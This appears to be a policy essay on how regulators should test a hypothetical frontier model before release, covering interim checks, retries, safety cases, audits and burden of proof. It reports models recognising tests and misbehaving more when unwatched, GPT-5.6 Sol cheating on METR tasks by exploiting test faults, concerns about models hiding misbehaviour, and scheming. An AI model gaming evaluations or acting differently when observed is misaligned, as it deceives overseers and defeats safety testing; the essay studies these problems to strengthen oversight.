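Pocock's rule uses the same bar for both tests. This makes early success easier, but a trial that continues to the end needs a noticeably stronger result than it would have without the early test. Pocock recommended against the rule for this reason. The O'Brien-Fleming rule allows early success only on very strong evidence. A useless drug would reach the halfway bar of 2.80 only about 0.26% of the time, so nearly all of the permitted error remains for the final test, and the final bar hardly rises.

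Early success is also less trustworthy because half the data leaves more room for luck and staff may still be learning how to run the trial. Under the O'Brien-Fleming rule, the bar is the same at both looks when measured as a running total instead of a z-score. To succeed halfway through the trial, a drug must therefore accumulate as much evidence as it would otherwise need by the end.

This is consistent with the case for a lower interim bar, because the 14.5% ceiling is for letting Heron continue to a final test, while the 2.80 bar is for skipping the rest of the testing. A company that asks for general release at the interim check because the results already look excellent should have to meet a higher bar than it would face at the end.

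An interim look that can stop a trial only for lack of promise doesn't create false positives. In simulations for *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, uncorrected looks of this kind lowered the false-positive rate to below 5%, but the trials missed more real effects. Similarly, if Heron's interim check can lead only to a stop or to more testing, it can't increase the chance of a wrongful general release, but it can cause more wrongful holds.

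Trials can also set a lower bar for stopping because of harm than for declaring early success. One Covid-19 trial protocol, *A multi-centre, randomized, double-blind, placebo-controlled clinical trial of the efficacy and safety* of chloroquine and other drugs, planned its first interim analysis after a quarter of the data. It set a z-score of 4.33 for early success and only 2.37 for signs of harm. The protocol's stated reason was that the trial was not trying to prove harm definitively. A regulator could adopt the same asymmetry for Heron.

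The traditional rules require researchers to schedule their looks at the data in advance. Newer "alpha-spending" methods specify how much of the permitted error researchers may use up by each point in the trial, so the number and dates of the looks can change. But as Lakens notes, the decision to take another look must not depend on the results so far. That is hard to guarantee at an AI company, where engineers watch the results every day.

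*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for bounding the chance that the next test session produces a kind of failure nobody has seen before. It focuses on new kinds of failure because developers can often fix the ones they know about. The method remains valid however often testers check the results. Before each session, an imaginary gambler bets that no new kind of failure will appear, at odds that would be fair if the chance of one were 10%. If the chance is really 10% or more, the gambler can't expect to make money and has at most a 5% chance of ever turning the starting stake into 20 times as much. If the stake does grow that much, the testers can stop and conclude with 95% confidence that the chance is below 10%.

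The method requires a lot of testing. When Li and colleagues tried it on records of real coding sessions, whose failures they had sorted into 538 kinds, reaching the 10% limit took an average of 3,045 sessions. Using an automated judge to label most of the sessions, with trusted labels for only a sample, reduced the number of trusted labels to 896 but raised the number of sessions to 8,943. The guarantee also requires testers to know how the mix of tasks in the test differs from the mix in actual use, which they have to partly guess for a new model.

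### Trying again after a failure

A developer can get much the same advantage from retaking a test as from looking early. Suppose a dangerous model has a 5% chance of passing. If it can make five independent attempts, its chance of passing at least once is

1 − 0.95⁵ = 22.6%.

With ten attempts the chance is 40%, and with twenty it is 64%.

In the earlier example of 1,000 models, each with a 10% chance of being dangerous, 810 safe models and 5 dangerous ones passed with one attempt each, for a net gain. With five attempts each, nearly all 900 safe models pass, but so do about 23 of the 100 dangerous ones. Dangerous models then make up 2.5% of those released, well over the 1% ceiling, and releasing them all produces a loss of more than 1,300 units. Even one free retry is too many, because it lets about 10 dangerous models through, and the loss from those outweighs the gain from the extra safe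 models.

Real attempts are rarely independent. If Heron fails because of a persistent weakness, it will probably fail the same test again, and the chance of an eventual pass is lower than 22.6%. If the developer can see which tasks Heron failed and train it on them, the chance can be much higher. The developer may also have fixed the problem, and then the regulator should want a second attempt. A pass looks the same in all three cases, so the regulator needs to know what happened between attempts.

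The simplest remedy is to register every attempt before it starts. The developer would tell someone outside the company which version it is testing, which tasks it will use, how many runs it will do and what will count as a pass. Failed and abandoned attempts would stay on the record. Medicine has similar reporting rules. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guide to reporting randomised trials, includes an item on explaining any interim analyses and stopping guidelines. Registration can require researchers to weaken their own claims. Khurdi fixed the criteria before testing a second group of models, and had to downgrade the initially favoured finding under those criteria.

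A regulator who counts attempts can also make each one harder to pass. If Heron may have up to five attempts, and a dangerous model has a 1% chance of passing each one, the chance that it passes at least one is just under 5%. For the 1% failure rate, this requires 459 clean runs per attempt instead of 299. If there is no limit on attempts, the regulator can halve the permitted chance of passing a dangerous model each time, starting at 2.5%. The first attempt then requires 368 clean runs and the fifth requires 643, but the total chance never exceeds 5%. *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values* (2026) proves this kind of guarantee for the safety of automatic control systems, with one limit on the total chance of error across all new certification tests.

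This makes honest retries more demanding, which is a disadvantage if the developer has improved the model. A fair regulator could give a substantially changed model a new error budget. But the developer would need to show that the change addressed the cause of the failure, and at least some of the new test should use tasks that the developer has never seen. Otherwise, a developer could get a new error budget by making a trivial change.

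### Why a clean record can mislead

These calculations account for chance error, but not for a test that measures the wrong thing. Repeating such a test only makes people more confident in the wrong answer.

A common problem is weak *elicitation*, where testers don't get the model to show everything it can do. Ziosi and colleagues note that tests may give a model less computing power, fewer attempts or poorer tools than its later users will have. Suppose Heron can complete a dangerous task on 2% of attempts. A team that tries ten times has an 18% chance of seeing it succeed, but a determined user who tries 200 times has a 98% chance. Testers who want to rule out an ability should therefore have at least the resources of the people they are worried about.

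A test can also become uninformative because it is too easy. If nearly every model gets a perfect score on a safety test, dangerous models pass about as often as safe ones, so a pass barely changes the odds that a model is safe. On a test of dangerous ability, a near-perfect score shows only that the model's limit is somewhere beyond the hardest tasks.

Changes the company makes after a test also matter, some more than others. If it adds a filter outside the model, the earlier results about the model's underlying abilities probably still hold, but the team has to test the safeguards again. A new tool can give the model abilities that the earlier results can't rule out. Even an unchanged model can behave differently if another company hosts it or users choose other settings, so Khurdi fixed the hosting provider and settings for runs through a shared service.

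Frequent updates bring back the problem of repeated attempts. If a company tests 12 dangerous updates and each has a 5% chance of passing, the company has a 46% chance of releasing at least one. The final determination should therefore name the exact version it covers.

**Models that recognise tests.** A model may behave differently when its surroundings look like a test. Of these problems, this is the hardest to solve with better statistics. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects recent measurements of how often models recognise tests. Anthropic's researchers examined a model's internal activity and found signs that it had recognised a test in about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark and 16% of those in a test of destructive coding. They found such signs in under 1% of real conversations. In one alignment test, Claude Opus 4.7 said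 in about 9% of transcripts that it might be in a test.

A model may recognise a test without behaving differently in it, but there is some direct evidence that recognition affects behaviour. Vishwarupe and colleagues cite experiments by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety-testing organisation, in which suppressing a model's reasoning about being tested made covert misbehaviour more common, and adding such reasoning made it less common.

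Vishwarupe and colleagues give an example in which a model behaves deceptively in 5% of test runs, against a limit of 10%. If deception is 20 percentage points more common in real use, the rate there is 25%, and the model passes a test that it should fail. Thirty thousand test runs would estimate the 5% very precisely but would not detect the 25%. They also prove that an average score over testing and real use can't reveal the difference between the two. A model that always misbehaves in one setting and never in the other has the same average as one that misbehaves half the time in both.

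They recommend running the same tasks in settings that look like tests and settings that look like ordinary use, then comparing the results. Logs from Heron's 500 users could supply some of the data on ordinary use, though some tasks have no ordinary version to compare. A failure is good evidence in either setting, because it shows that the model can do something dangerous. The doubt is mainly about passes, which are the evidence a developer needs for release.

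### The measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, published an evaluation that ran into several of these problems. It tried to measure the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The test used over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same standard setup. It counted a run as cheating if the model exploited faults in the test environment or used methods that the task ruled out. The measured time horizon depended heavily on how METR scored those runs.

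| Scoring of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

For comparison, METR had earlier estimated 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes. METR did not consider any of the three figures for Sol a robust measurement.

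Suppose a rule required stronger safeguards for any model with a time horizon above 24 hours. Sol would be below the limit under METR's usual scoring, though the interval extends to 40 hours, and above it under either alternative. Counting these runs as failures is reasonable when measuring whether a model can do the task as set, but when the purpose is to show that a model is not too capable, it lowers the estimate and favours release. A regulator should fix the scoring rule before the test and ask for the result under the alternatives as well. If the results lead to different decisions, the test is inconclusive.

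METR found it somewhat reassuring that OpenAI had detected and reported such overt cheating, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. METR added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. A better score for the next model could mean that the model is safer or that the test no longer catches the problem. METR says that traditional pre-release testing can't distinguish between the two without deep access to the company's internal systems.

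METR still concluded that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other benchmark scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities, because its own test could not support the conclusion alone.

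## What must a safety case show at each stage?

METR had to combine several kinds of evidence to reach its conclusion about Sol. A safety case sets out such reasoning step by step, so that others can see what evidence each conclusion depends on.

### The parts of a safety case

A safety case argues for a top-level claim, such as "releasing Heron to the public is acceptably safe". The developer breaks this claim into sub-claims until each is specific enough to support with evidence. Every step depends on an assumption, called a *warrant* or side-claim, that links the support to the claim above it. A *defeater* is a reason that would undo a step.

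*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through part of a safety case about cyberattacks. The main claim is that a company can detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take its model offline within seven days. Three sub-claims support it. Monitoring detects the attack within one day, the company revises its safety case within five days, and it takes the model offline within one more day. The assumption linking these to the main claim is that each activity starts as soon as the last one ends, since a delay between them could push the total past seven days. The evidence for the third sub-claim is a successful emergency drill, which counts only if the drill resembled a real emergency.

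A critic can attack the drill in three ways. Records of a real shutdown that took three days would contradict the claim. An incomplete log would cast doubt on the evidence. The critic could also accept that the drill went perfectly but argue that it is weak evidence of what executives would do under pressure, because no customers were going to lose service that day.

Until someone answers a defeater or accepts it as a minor remaining doubt, the decision-maker has no justification for relying on the claim it affects or on any claim that depends on that one, even though those claims may still be true.

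### Lacking an ability or having enough safeguards

An *inability argument* is the claim that the model can't do the dangerous task even without safeguards. A *control argument* is the claim that the safeguards would prevent serious harm even if the model can do the task.

For an inability argument, the developer needs evidence that every route to the harm requires the ability the model is said to lack. It then has to test for that ability with the safeguards off and with tools as good as a determined user would have, and show that the model did not hide what it can do. For a control argument, the developer has to state how capable an adversary it assumes, then measure how often the safeguards stop that adversary and how fast staff respond when they fail. It also has to show that the safeguards it tested are the ones in use and that they don't all fail for the same reason.

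The two are easy to confuse. Google DeepMind published a case that its Gemini 2.5 model lacked the stealth and awareness of its situation needed to cause severe harm through *scheming*, which means covertly pursuing aims its operators don't share. But the case assumed Google's internal oversight. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this made it a control argument. Customers don't get Google's oversight with the model, so the conclusion doesn't transfer to their use of it. A control argument for Heron on the company's servers would likewise fail if the company published the weights, because users could remove the safeguards.

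The same paper predicts that inability arguments will stop working for the most capable models, citing the stealth of the OpenAI agents that in 2026 attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Developers could argue instead that a model is safe because it wouldn't try to do harm, but the team knew of no such case that a customer could use. Most customers therefore have to write their own control arguments.

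### A case at a project gate

To see how hard it is to write a safety case, Barrett and colleagues wrote one for RobotCorp, an imaginary company whose robots work alongside people in factories and laboratories. RobotCorp wants a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5 to write software for its products. The safety case's top claim is that the chance of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty. It includes harm that the agent's code causes later in products already sold.

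The team first tried to justify deploying the agent throughout the company based on Google's case, but found objections it could not answer. It then limited the agent to product developers, added new controls and changed the decision, so that at a project gate the head of product development now decides only whether to fund building the controls and gathering the evidence. For this gate, the team argues that the top claim would follow if RobotCorp built the specified controls and the evidence met its targets, not that the agent is safe.

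The case divides the permitted risk among the possible causes. Half goes to malicious use by people, a quarter to mistakes by the agent and a quarter, or 1 in 40,000, to scheming. For sabotage hidden in product code, the case relies mainly on two layers of protection. Physical limits on the robots hold whatever the software does, and a set of checks is meant to catch harmful code before it enters the product:

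- Every change must match an approved request.
- Several tools with different blind spots examine it.
- Another analysis looks for attacks split across many harmless-looking changes.
- Two people review changes that affect safety, without first seeing the agent's explanation.
- If they confirm sabotage, RobotCorp suspends the agent and withdraws its code.

In the safety case, E is the share of sabotage attempts that these checks must catch, but it has no value yet. Some invented figures show how RobotCorp could derive one. Suppose the agent makes one attempt in three months, and the physical limits fail to prevent harm from 1% of sabotaged code. The checks can then miss at most 0.25% of attempts, because 0.25% × 1% is 1 in 40,000. To be 95% confident that the checks miss no more than that, RobotCorp would have to plant 1,197 representative attempts and catch them all.

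Even then, the two layers must fail independently. If the sabotage that gets past the checks is also hard to stop with physical limits, and those limits fail against it 10% of the time, the risk rises to 1 in 4,000. One of the team's open objections is that the code checks might share a weakness in this way.

| Part of the case | Left open at the gate | Needed before deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | E has no value | A target derived from the risk limit, and results that meet it |
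| Evidence for the code checks | A list of tests "to be gathered" | The results |
| Division of risk | Product code takes the whole 1 in 40,000 for scheming, and direct attacks on company systems have no figure | Shares that add up to the limit |
| Malicious use and mistakes | Left to separate safety cases | Completed cases |
| Defeaters | 18 listed, nearly all unresolved | Each one answered, or accepted as a minor remaining risk |

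The gate should still be able to stop a project. "A case could be made" is a lenient test because someone can usually imagine evidence that would complete an argument. Kaplow found the same weakness in "plausible". Two features of the RobotCorp case make the test stricter.

Google's case had assumed that oversight would be as effective against an AI as against human staff. Nobody had put a figure on that, so no test result could count against it. The team replaced the assumption with E, which a test can show to be too low. The list of defeaters also records whether more work could remove them. The team thought that better evidence could not settle one serious objection, that using the agent might change employees' behaviour in unforeseeable ways. A reviewer should deal with an objection like that at the gate, because waiting for the final case won't help.

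In the example, the team also made no estimate of what the controls would cost or how much the company would gain from the agent. The head of product development needs both estimates to decide whether to spend money.

RobotCorp's gate resembles a reactor's construction permit, because a "go" decision leads to spending but doesn't expose anyone to the agent. Heron's interim check gives 500 people access, so its developer needs two arguments. The argument that eight weeks of limited access is acceptably safe must be complete and include results for the controls on those users. The argument for general release can still be conditional, as long as the developer specifies what evidence is missing and what results would count as failure.

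### Putting a number on confidence

Barrett and colleagues (2025) used Assurance 2.0, a method developed by Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. The developer first builds the positive case and checks that its conclusion follows from its premises. The developer and outside critics then search for defeaters, which are reasons the case might be wrong, and try to answer them. Finally, someone decides whether the remaining doubts are small enough to accept. The goal is a justification that has been challenged until no credible doubt could change the decision.

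The method requires checking the logic before calculating a probability that the argument holds. For the seven-day claim, the team assumed that the evidence gave 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in the three sub-claims, and added some doubt about each linking assumption. Multiplying the confidence levels for the sub-claims and assumptions gave 20%. A more cautious calculation, which subtracts every doubt from 100%, gave a negative number, so the team rounded it up to zero.

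Working backwards, the team found that they would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven components to be 95% confident in the seven-day claim. For 99% confidence, which would match Heron's 1% ceiling, they would need about 99.86% in each. A full safety case has many more than seven components, and the team doubted that anyone could justify these figures for claims about the future, such as whether executives would shut down a profitable model.

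These percentages are levels of confidence in the safety argument, not estimates of how likely the model is to be dangerous. If the company takes eight days to shut the model down, the seven-day claim is false, but there may have been no attack to stop. A decision-maker who read 20% confidence in the argument as an 80% chance of danger would hold back almost every release.

The calculation can also give a thorough case a lower score than a careless one, because adding a relevant claim with any doubt attached lowers the total. Separate lines of evidence for the same claim should raise the total, but the simple formulas leave this out. If two independent lines each have a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is 1%.

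Bloomfield and Rushby advise using the results to compare arguments or find weak points, not as absolute values. In an interview study that the 2025 paper cites, 13 of 19 safety practitioners had a negative view of numerical methods and only one had a positive view.

The team also tried to make the inputs less subjective. It had 50 copies of a small OpenAI model play experts, such as economists and policy analysts, and revise their estimates over several rounds. The panel's estimate of the chance that developers have an incentive not to shut down a model was 67%, with a spread of about 6 points between repeated runs. This shows the procedure is repeatable, but copies of one model can easily share an error. The panel produced better-calibrated forecasts than the human forecasting site Metaculus on 100 selected questions, but those questions had known answers, and forecasting news events is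 a different task from judging objections to a safety case.

The paper advises showing confidence visually instead of in text where possible, because the executives who make the decision may have little technical background. It also says that decision-makers benefit from knowing the main sources of doubt as well as the level of confidence. Unlike a line reading "overall confidence: 95%", a diagram of Heron's case could show every claim that an unanswered defeater leaves unsupported, up to and including the top-level claim.

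In the later paper on RobotCorp, Barrett and colleagues add tests of whether the decision-maker understands the safety case. The decision-maker would have to explain the argument unaided, predict what would follow if a control proved unreliable, and find an error planted in the case. They would also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. The team has not yet tried out these tests.

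### Arguing towards a chosen conclusion

A clear, well-organised safety case can still be written to justify a decision the company has already made. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, trace part of this danger to how AI researchers have adapted the method. They point out that safety cases are used in AI mainly because of their record in industries such as nuclear power, where Britain introduced them in 1965. In those industries, engineers begin the case when development starts and keep revising it until they retire the system. They identify what could go wrong, try to remove each hazard, reduce the ones they can't remove, and record who accepted the remaining risk.

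Most AI safety cases start after development and argue that the finished model is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft, which are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their design, not because they don't crash in tests. If AI developers leave out most of what made safety cases useful in other industries, their success there is no longer a reason to trust the ones for AI.

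For Heron, the important early choices might include leaving pathogen data out of the training material or accepting a design that makes the model's reasoning harder to read. The company has already made these choices by the interim check. Safety cases for training, which OpenAI has proposed requiring, would require the company to make its safety argument earlier.

The critics also warn of "paper safety", in which the case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that rubber-stamps the decision. Two other objections come from within AI safety research. Greenblatt argues that safety cases make people reason worse, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Bowen and colleagues worry that developers may stop testing once they have one compelling case. Feakins and colleagues answer that a proper safety case involves gathering evidence throughout development and continues after release,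 so these objections apply to safety cases done badly.

That is a fair defence of the theory, but a regulator has to plan for the cases that companies will write under pressure to launch. The critique is based on practice in other industries. Its example case covers deceptive models and models that help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and includes controls before, during and after deployment. The example's evidence comes from published research, so it illustrates a better structure but doesn't show that such a case would identify dangers that current cases miss.

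In their 2025 paper, Barrett and colleagues describe how a developer's team, wanting its case to succeed, may choose test tasks on which a dangerous ability is less likely to appear. This would bias the results before anyone analyses them. They don't expect the team to become neutral, and compare it to a defence lawyer, whose one-sidedness is tolerable because a prosecutor argues the other side.

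In their procedure, the team attacks its own case first, then colleagues who didn't build it do so, and finally outsiders do. The team revises the case after each round. Reviewers use a checklist to look for common faults, such as a test that assumes what it is supposed to prove, or a word like "uplift" that has a stricter meaning at the top of the argument than at the bottom. Their example of what outsiders can add is a review of a missile defence system that uncovered a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved attributed the discovery partly to the reviewers having no strong wish to confirm that the system was safe. One example can't show how often outside review finds serious faults, but in this case it found one that the insiders had missed.

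The two sides' biases won't cancel out if only one side can see the evidence. A prosecutor who knew only what the defence chose to disclose would lose many cases she should win.

AI systems add another difficulty because the model may help write its own safety case. In the RobotCorp case, tests written by the agent do not count as evidence until someone establishes the result independently, and the agent must not have written or modified the tools that check its code. Heron's developer should also record which parts of the case Heron worked on and have someone check them without Heron's help.

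### What independent reviewers need to see

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an outside audit can support.

| Level | Usual length | Auditors' access | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks to a few months | The model through an interface, and selected internal information | Gaps between documents and practice, or any deliberate concealment |
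| 2 | Months | Internal logs, full safety cases, staff interviews, and the model with all safeguards removed | Problems in areas they didn't sample, or sophisticated fraud |
| 3 | Several years | Every model's internal workings, and any process or decision | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4 | Continuous | The same, plus tamper-evident records and unannounced inspections | Entirely new methods of evasion |

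A level 1 auditor largely trusts the company's statements. A level 2 auditor verifies most or all of the safety case and repeats a sample of the company's tests, which could reveal that the company reported only favourable results. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as the minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026 they thought the two highest levels were not yet feasible. They guessed that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more.

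The auditors would have to disclose their financial ties to the company and observe a waiting period before moving between auditing and industry. They could choose their own tests and run them where the company couldn't watch. If the company refused access without a good reason, they should draw an *adverse inference*, which means counting the missing evidence against the company. Without this rule, a company could improve its chances by withholding a bad result, regardless of who has to submit the case.

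These levels are a proposal, and nobody has measured how many faults each one catches. Several of the people who wrote it work for organisations that test AI models, so they have an interest in more auditing. But the case for access doesn't depend on the details of the scheme, because someone who sees only a company's summary can't check whether it leaves out failed tests.

Heron's interim check comes four weeks after training, which leaves enough time for a short level 1 audit. The final determination comes eight weeks later, so level 2 auditors who begin when training ends have about 12 weeks. That is tight for work that takes months, and bringing them in earlier would be safer.

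### When a finished case stops applying

Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors' findings should list the conditions under which they hold and lapse automatically when an important one fails. RobotCorp's case similarly ties the claim to a particular model version, supporting software and set of permissions. If any of these changes, the agent can suggest code but can't add it to the product until it passes the checks again. An equivalent rule for Heron could let the company keep developing an updated version while users stay on the approved one. If the new evidence also casts doubt on the approved version, the company would need to restrict access to it.

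The table applies these requirements to Heron. The audit levels are my suggestion, since Brundage and colleagues don't assign them to stages of release.

| | Interim check | Final determination |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | 500 vetted users for eight weeks on the company's servers | The exact version, safeguards and form of access offered to the public |
| Open assumptions | Allowed if they concern only general release, and each has a planned test and a result that would count as failure | None that could change the decision; a named person accepts any minor doubts |
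| Independence of review | Colleagues outside the team, plus a level 1 audit | A level 2 audit that verifies the safety case and repeats some of its tests |
| What reopens the decision | A change to the model, tools, safeguards or group of users; a serious incident; a failed control | The same events, plus new evidence from public use or a plan to publish the weights |

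## Should the developer or the regulator carry the burden of proof?

Even a thorough, honest safety case can leave the panel unsure whether Heron is below the ceiling for that stage. When that happens, the side that bears the burden of persuasion loses.

### The case for making the developer prove safety

*Affirmative safety* is the principle that a developer must present positive evidence that its system is safe, not just a lack of evidence that it is dangerous. In *Affirmative safety*, Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose that a regulator name the main risks and set a limit on the probability of each, and that developers show that their work stays below these limits. Their illustrative limits are 1 in 100,000 for AI-enabled biological weapons and for loss of human control, 1 in 10,000 for misinformation that threatens democratic institutions, and 1 in 1,000 for an unprecedented concentration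 of power. They don't give a time period for these limits, so a real rule would have to specify whether each one covers a year or a model's whole life.

The evidence could come from the model's behaviour, internal workings or training, and from the company's security and emergency plans. One suggested test uses a group of models that all give the same answers to a set of questions, although some would ignore instructions if nobody seemed to be watching. The developer has to identify those models by examining their internal workings. A developer that fails this test has little basis for claiming that it would notice if Heron were deceptive.

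Supporters of placing the burden on the developer point out that it knows things the regulator doesn't, such as what went into the training data and which early tests failed. Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, argue that when a regulator has to prove that a system breaks the rules, this private knowledge gives companies considerable room to evade them. Trade-secret protections often prevent the regulator from demanding the weights and training records. The developer can also produce evidence more cheaply, because it already has the model, the computers and the engineers.

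Knowledge and cost support giving the developer the burden of production more strongly than they support giving it the burden of persuasion, and a law can assign the two burdens separately.

The developer should arguably carry the burden of proof because it collects the profit from a release, while strangers bear most of the harm if the release goes badly. If nobody knows how large the risk is, the developer would then have to hold the model back. Opponents can answer that users also gain from a release, sometimes more than the company does, so holding it back imposes a loss on people who had no say in the decision.

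The most persuasive reason to put the burden on the developer is that a missing test then counts against it. If the regulator must prove danger, a developer that never checks whether Heron can help design a pathogen has no bad result to hand over, even under a disclosure rule. The regulator could order the test, but it would have to think of it first, and the developer could run it half-heartedly. A developer that must prove safety may be tempted to choose easy tests or to repeat failed ones until the model passes, but a regulator that registers every attempt can catch that more easily than it can discover a danger nobody has looked for.

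Many company policies instead require evidence of danger before development stops. Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *Taking control*, object that a policy built on tests for dangerous abilities reverses the burden of proof, because it lets the company keep building larger models until a danger has appeared. They would prohibit development above a certain amount of computing power unless the developer first provides evidence of safety. Raman and colleagues also recommend that developers have to show safety, with thresholds that err on the side of safety when data are scarce.

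### The case for making the regulator prove danger

The first difficulty with requiring affirmative safety is that developers may be unable to show it. Miotti and Wasil concede that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". Wasil and colleagues wrote in 2024 that research on models' internal workings had not yet produced a finding that could meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that nobody knew how to guarantee that a powerful model reports its beliefs accurately. METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026 suggests that the problem remains. Tests also cannot prove a model safe, however many it passes, although failing one can prove it dangerous. If no developer can meet the standard, a duty to prove safety is in effect a ban.

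Supporters of the duty can reply that it doesn't require proof of zero risk, and that a developer can make a narrower claim, such as one about 500 monitored users. If the best available evidence still leaves Heron above the ceiling, holding it back is the right decision, however hard the developer tried. Wasil and colleagues quote the physicist Richard Feynman, who argued about the Challenger space shuttle that surviving earlier flights with damaged seals did not guarantee the next flight would be safe, because nobody fully understood the damage.

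This reply is sound if a wrongful release is about 99 times as bad as a wrongful hold. But a government that knows no developer can currently pass should openly declare a moratorium. Otherwise, companies will spend money on applications that can't succeed, and the public will think a genuine review is taking place.

The benefit lost to wrongful holds is another argument for putting the burden on the regulator, but the formula for the ceiling already includes that benefit, as B. If officials underestimate B, they should correct the estimate and raise the ceiling. Changing the burden as well would count the same benefit twice. The worry that officials may be too cautious is still reasonable. People who would have benefited from a model usually never learn what they missed, so they don't complain, and an official who approves a disaster will face an inquiry, while one who delays a useful product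 probably won't. One remedy is to make officials publish an estimate of the benefit lost to each hold.

A burden of proof that requires expensive tests hurts small developers more than large ones. Suppose testing costs $10 million and a safe model passes 90% of the time. A company that expects $1 billion from release will barely notice the cost. A small company that expects $11 million would receive only $9.9 million on average, less than the tests cost, so it won't apply even though its model is safe. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) says that a review should not be so onerous that it deters responsible competition.

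A refundable deposit would work better than having the government pay for the tests, which would let a company with a dangerous model apply for free and hope to pass by chance. If each applicant pays $10 million and gets it back on passing, the small company with a safe model has only a 10% chance of losing the deposit. Its expected gain is $8.9 million, so it applies. A company that knows its model is dangerous might have only a 5% chance of passing and getting its deposit back.

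The last argument is that officials may misuse the power to refuse a release. Sexton supports mandatory review and says a model that fails should not reach the public, but warns that an administration could use this authority for purposes other than safety. The memo's main example is the government's suspension of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, which Sexton says did not follow a systematic evaluation. One proposed protection is to have licensed private auditors review models, but companies would pay these auditors, so they might approve whatever their clients want.

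Putting the burden on the regulator would make it harder to refuse a release without good grounds, but it would also make favouritism easier. An official could help a favoured company by doing nothing, and the model would be released without any decision for a court to review. Officials should therefore have to give reasons for allowing a model's release as well as for holding it back, whichever side carries the burden.

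### Why the burden affects which products arrive

Approval rules also influence who applies, an effect that the formula for the ceiling leaves out but economists have studied. Tetenov (2014), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing and Private Information*, considers a company that knows its product is bad but would still profit from approval. If testing costs C, approval is worth R to the company, and a bad product passes with probability a, the company gains by applying when

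a × R > C.

To deter it, the regulator must therefore keep a below C / R.

*Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a $10 million drug trial that leads to approval for 5% of useless drugs and 80% of effective ones. If approval brings $100 million, the maker of a useless drug expects 5% of that, or $5 million, so it doesn't run the trial. If approval brings $1 billion, it expects $50 million and runs the trial. If companies then test 20 useless drugs for every effective one, 56% of the approved drugs will be useless. To deter the makers of useless drugs, the regulator has to keep the pass rate for those drugs below $10 million / $1 billion, or 1%.

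Bates and colleagues apply the same calculation to simplified versions of the FDA's rules, assuming the trials cost $50 million. The table gives the expected gain or loss from submitting a placebo.

| Evidence required | Chance of approving a placebo | Profit of $1 billion | Profit of $10 billion | Profit of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two successful trials | 0.0625% | −$49 million | −$44 million | +$13 million |
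| One trial with a strong result | 0.5% | −$45 million | $0 | +$450 million |
| Success in either of two trials | 4.94% | −$1 million | +$444 million | +$4.9 billion |

Tetenov (2016) calculates in *An economic theory of statistical testing* that the FDA could tolerate an error rate of about 15% for an average large trial and still deter useless drugs. Bates and colleagues reach a stricter conclusion because they consider unusually cheap trials and unusually profitable drugs. They also criticise the drug-approval study that recommended error rates as high as 27.9% for the deadliest diseases, because it ignored how companies would respond. At that rate, a $50 million trial deters a company with a useless drug only if approval would bring it less than about $179 million.

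Heron's final test passes 5% of dangerous models. If the test costs $10 million and release is worth $1 billion, a developer that knows its model is dangerous expects to gain $40 million by applying. If half of the dangerous models are discovered after release, a fine would have to exceed $1.6 billion to deter the developer. If the regulator carries the burden and can prove danger for only half of dangerous models, the developer expects to gain $490 million without a fine.

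Splitting the review into stages can weaken deterrence. Suppose 20% of dangerous models pass a $2 million interim check and 5% of those pass an $8 million final test. Overall, 1% pass both, and the two tests together cost $10 million, as before. But the developer pays for the final test only if its model passes the interim check, so it expects to spend $3.6 million for an expected return of $10 million. To deter it, the regulator would have to reduce the overall pass rate below 0.36%. Any income from limited access would lower the required rate further.

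However, these calculations assume that the company knows its product is bad. Bates and colleagues acknowledge that drug companies seldom know this, and that lawsuits, cautious insurers and damage to reputation also discourage bad applications. AI developers are often unsure too. A developer that thinks Heron has a 10% chance of being dangerous has an 81.5% chance of passing and expects to receive $815 million, so no realistic testing cost would deter it. Testing costs therefore won't deter a developer that avoids finding out whether its model is dangerous, which is another reason to count missing tests against the developer.

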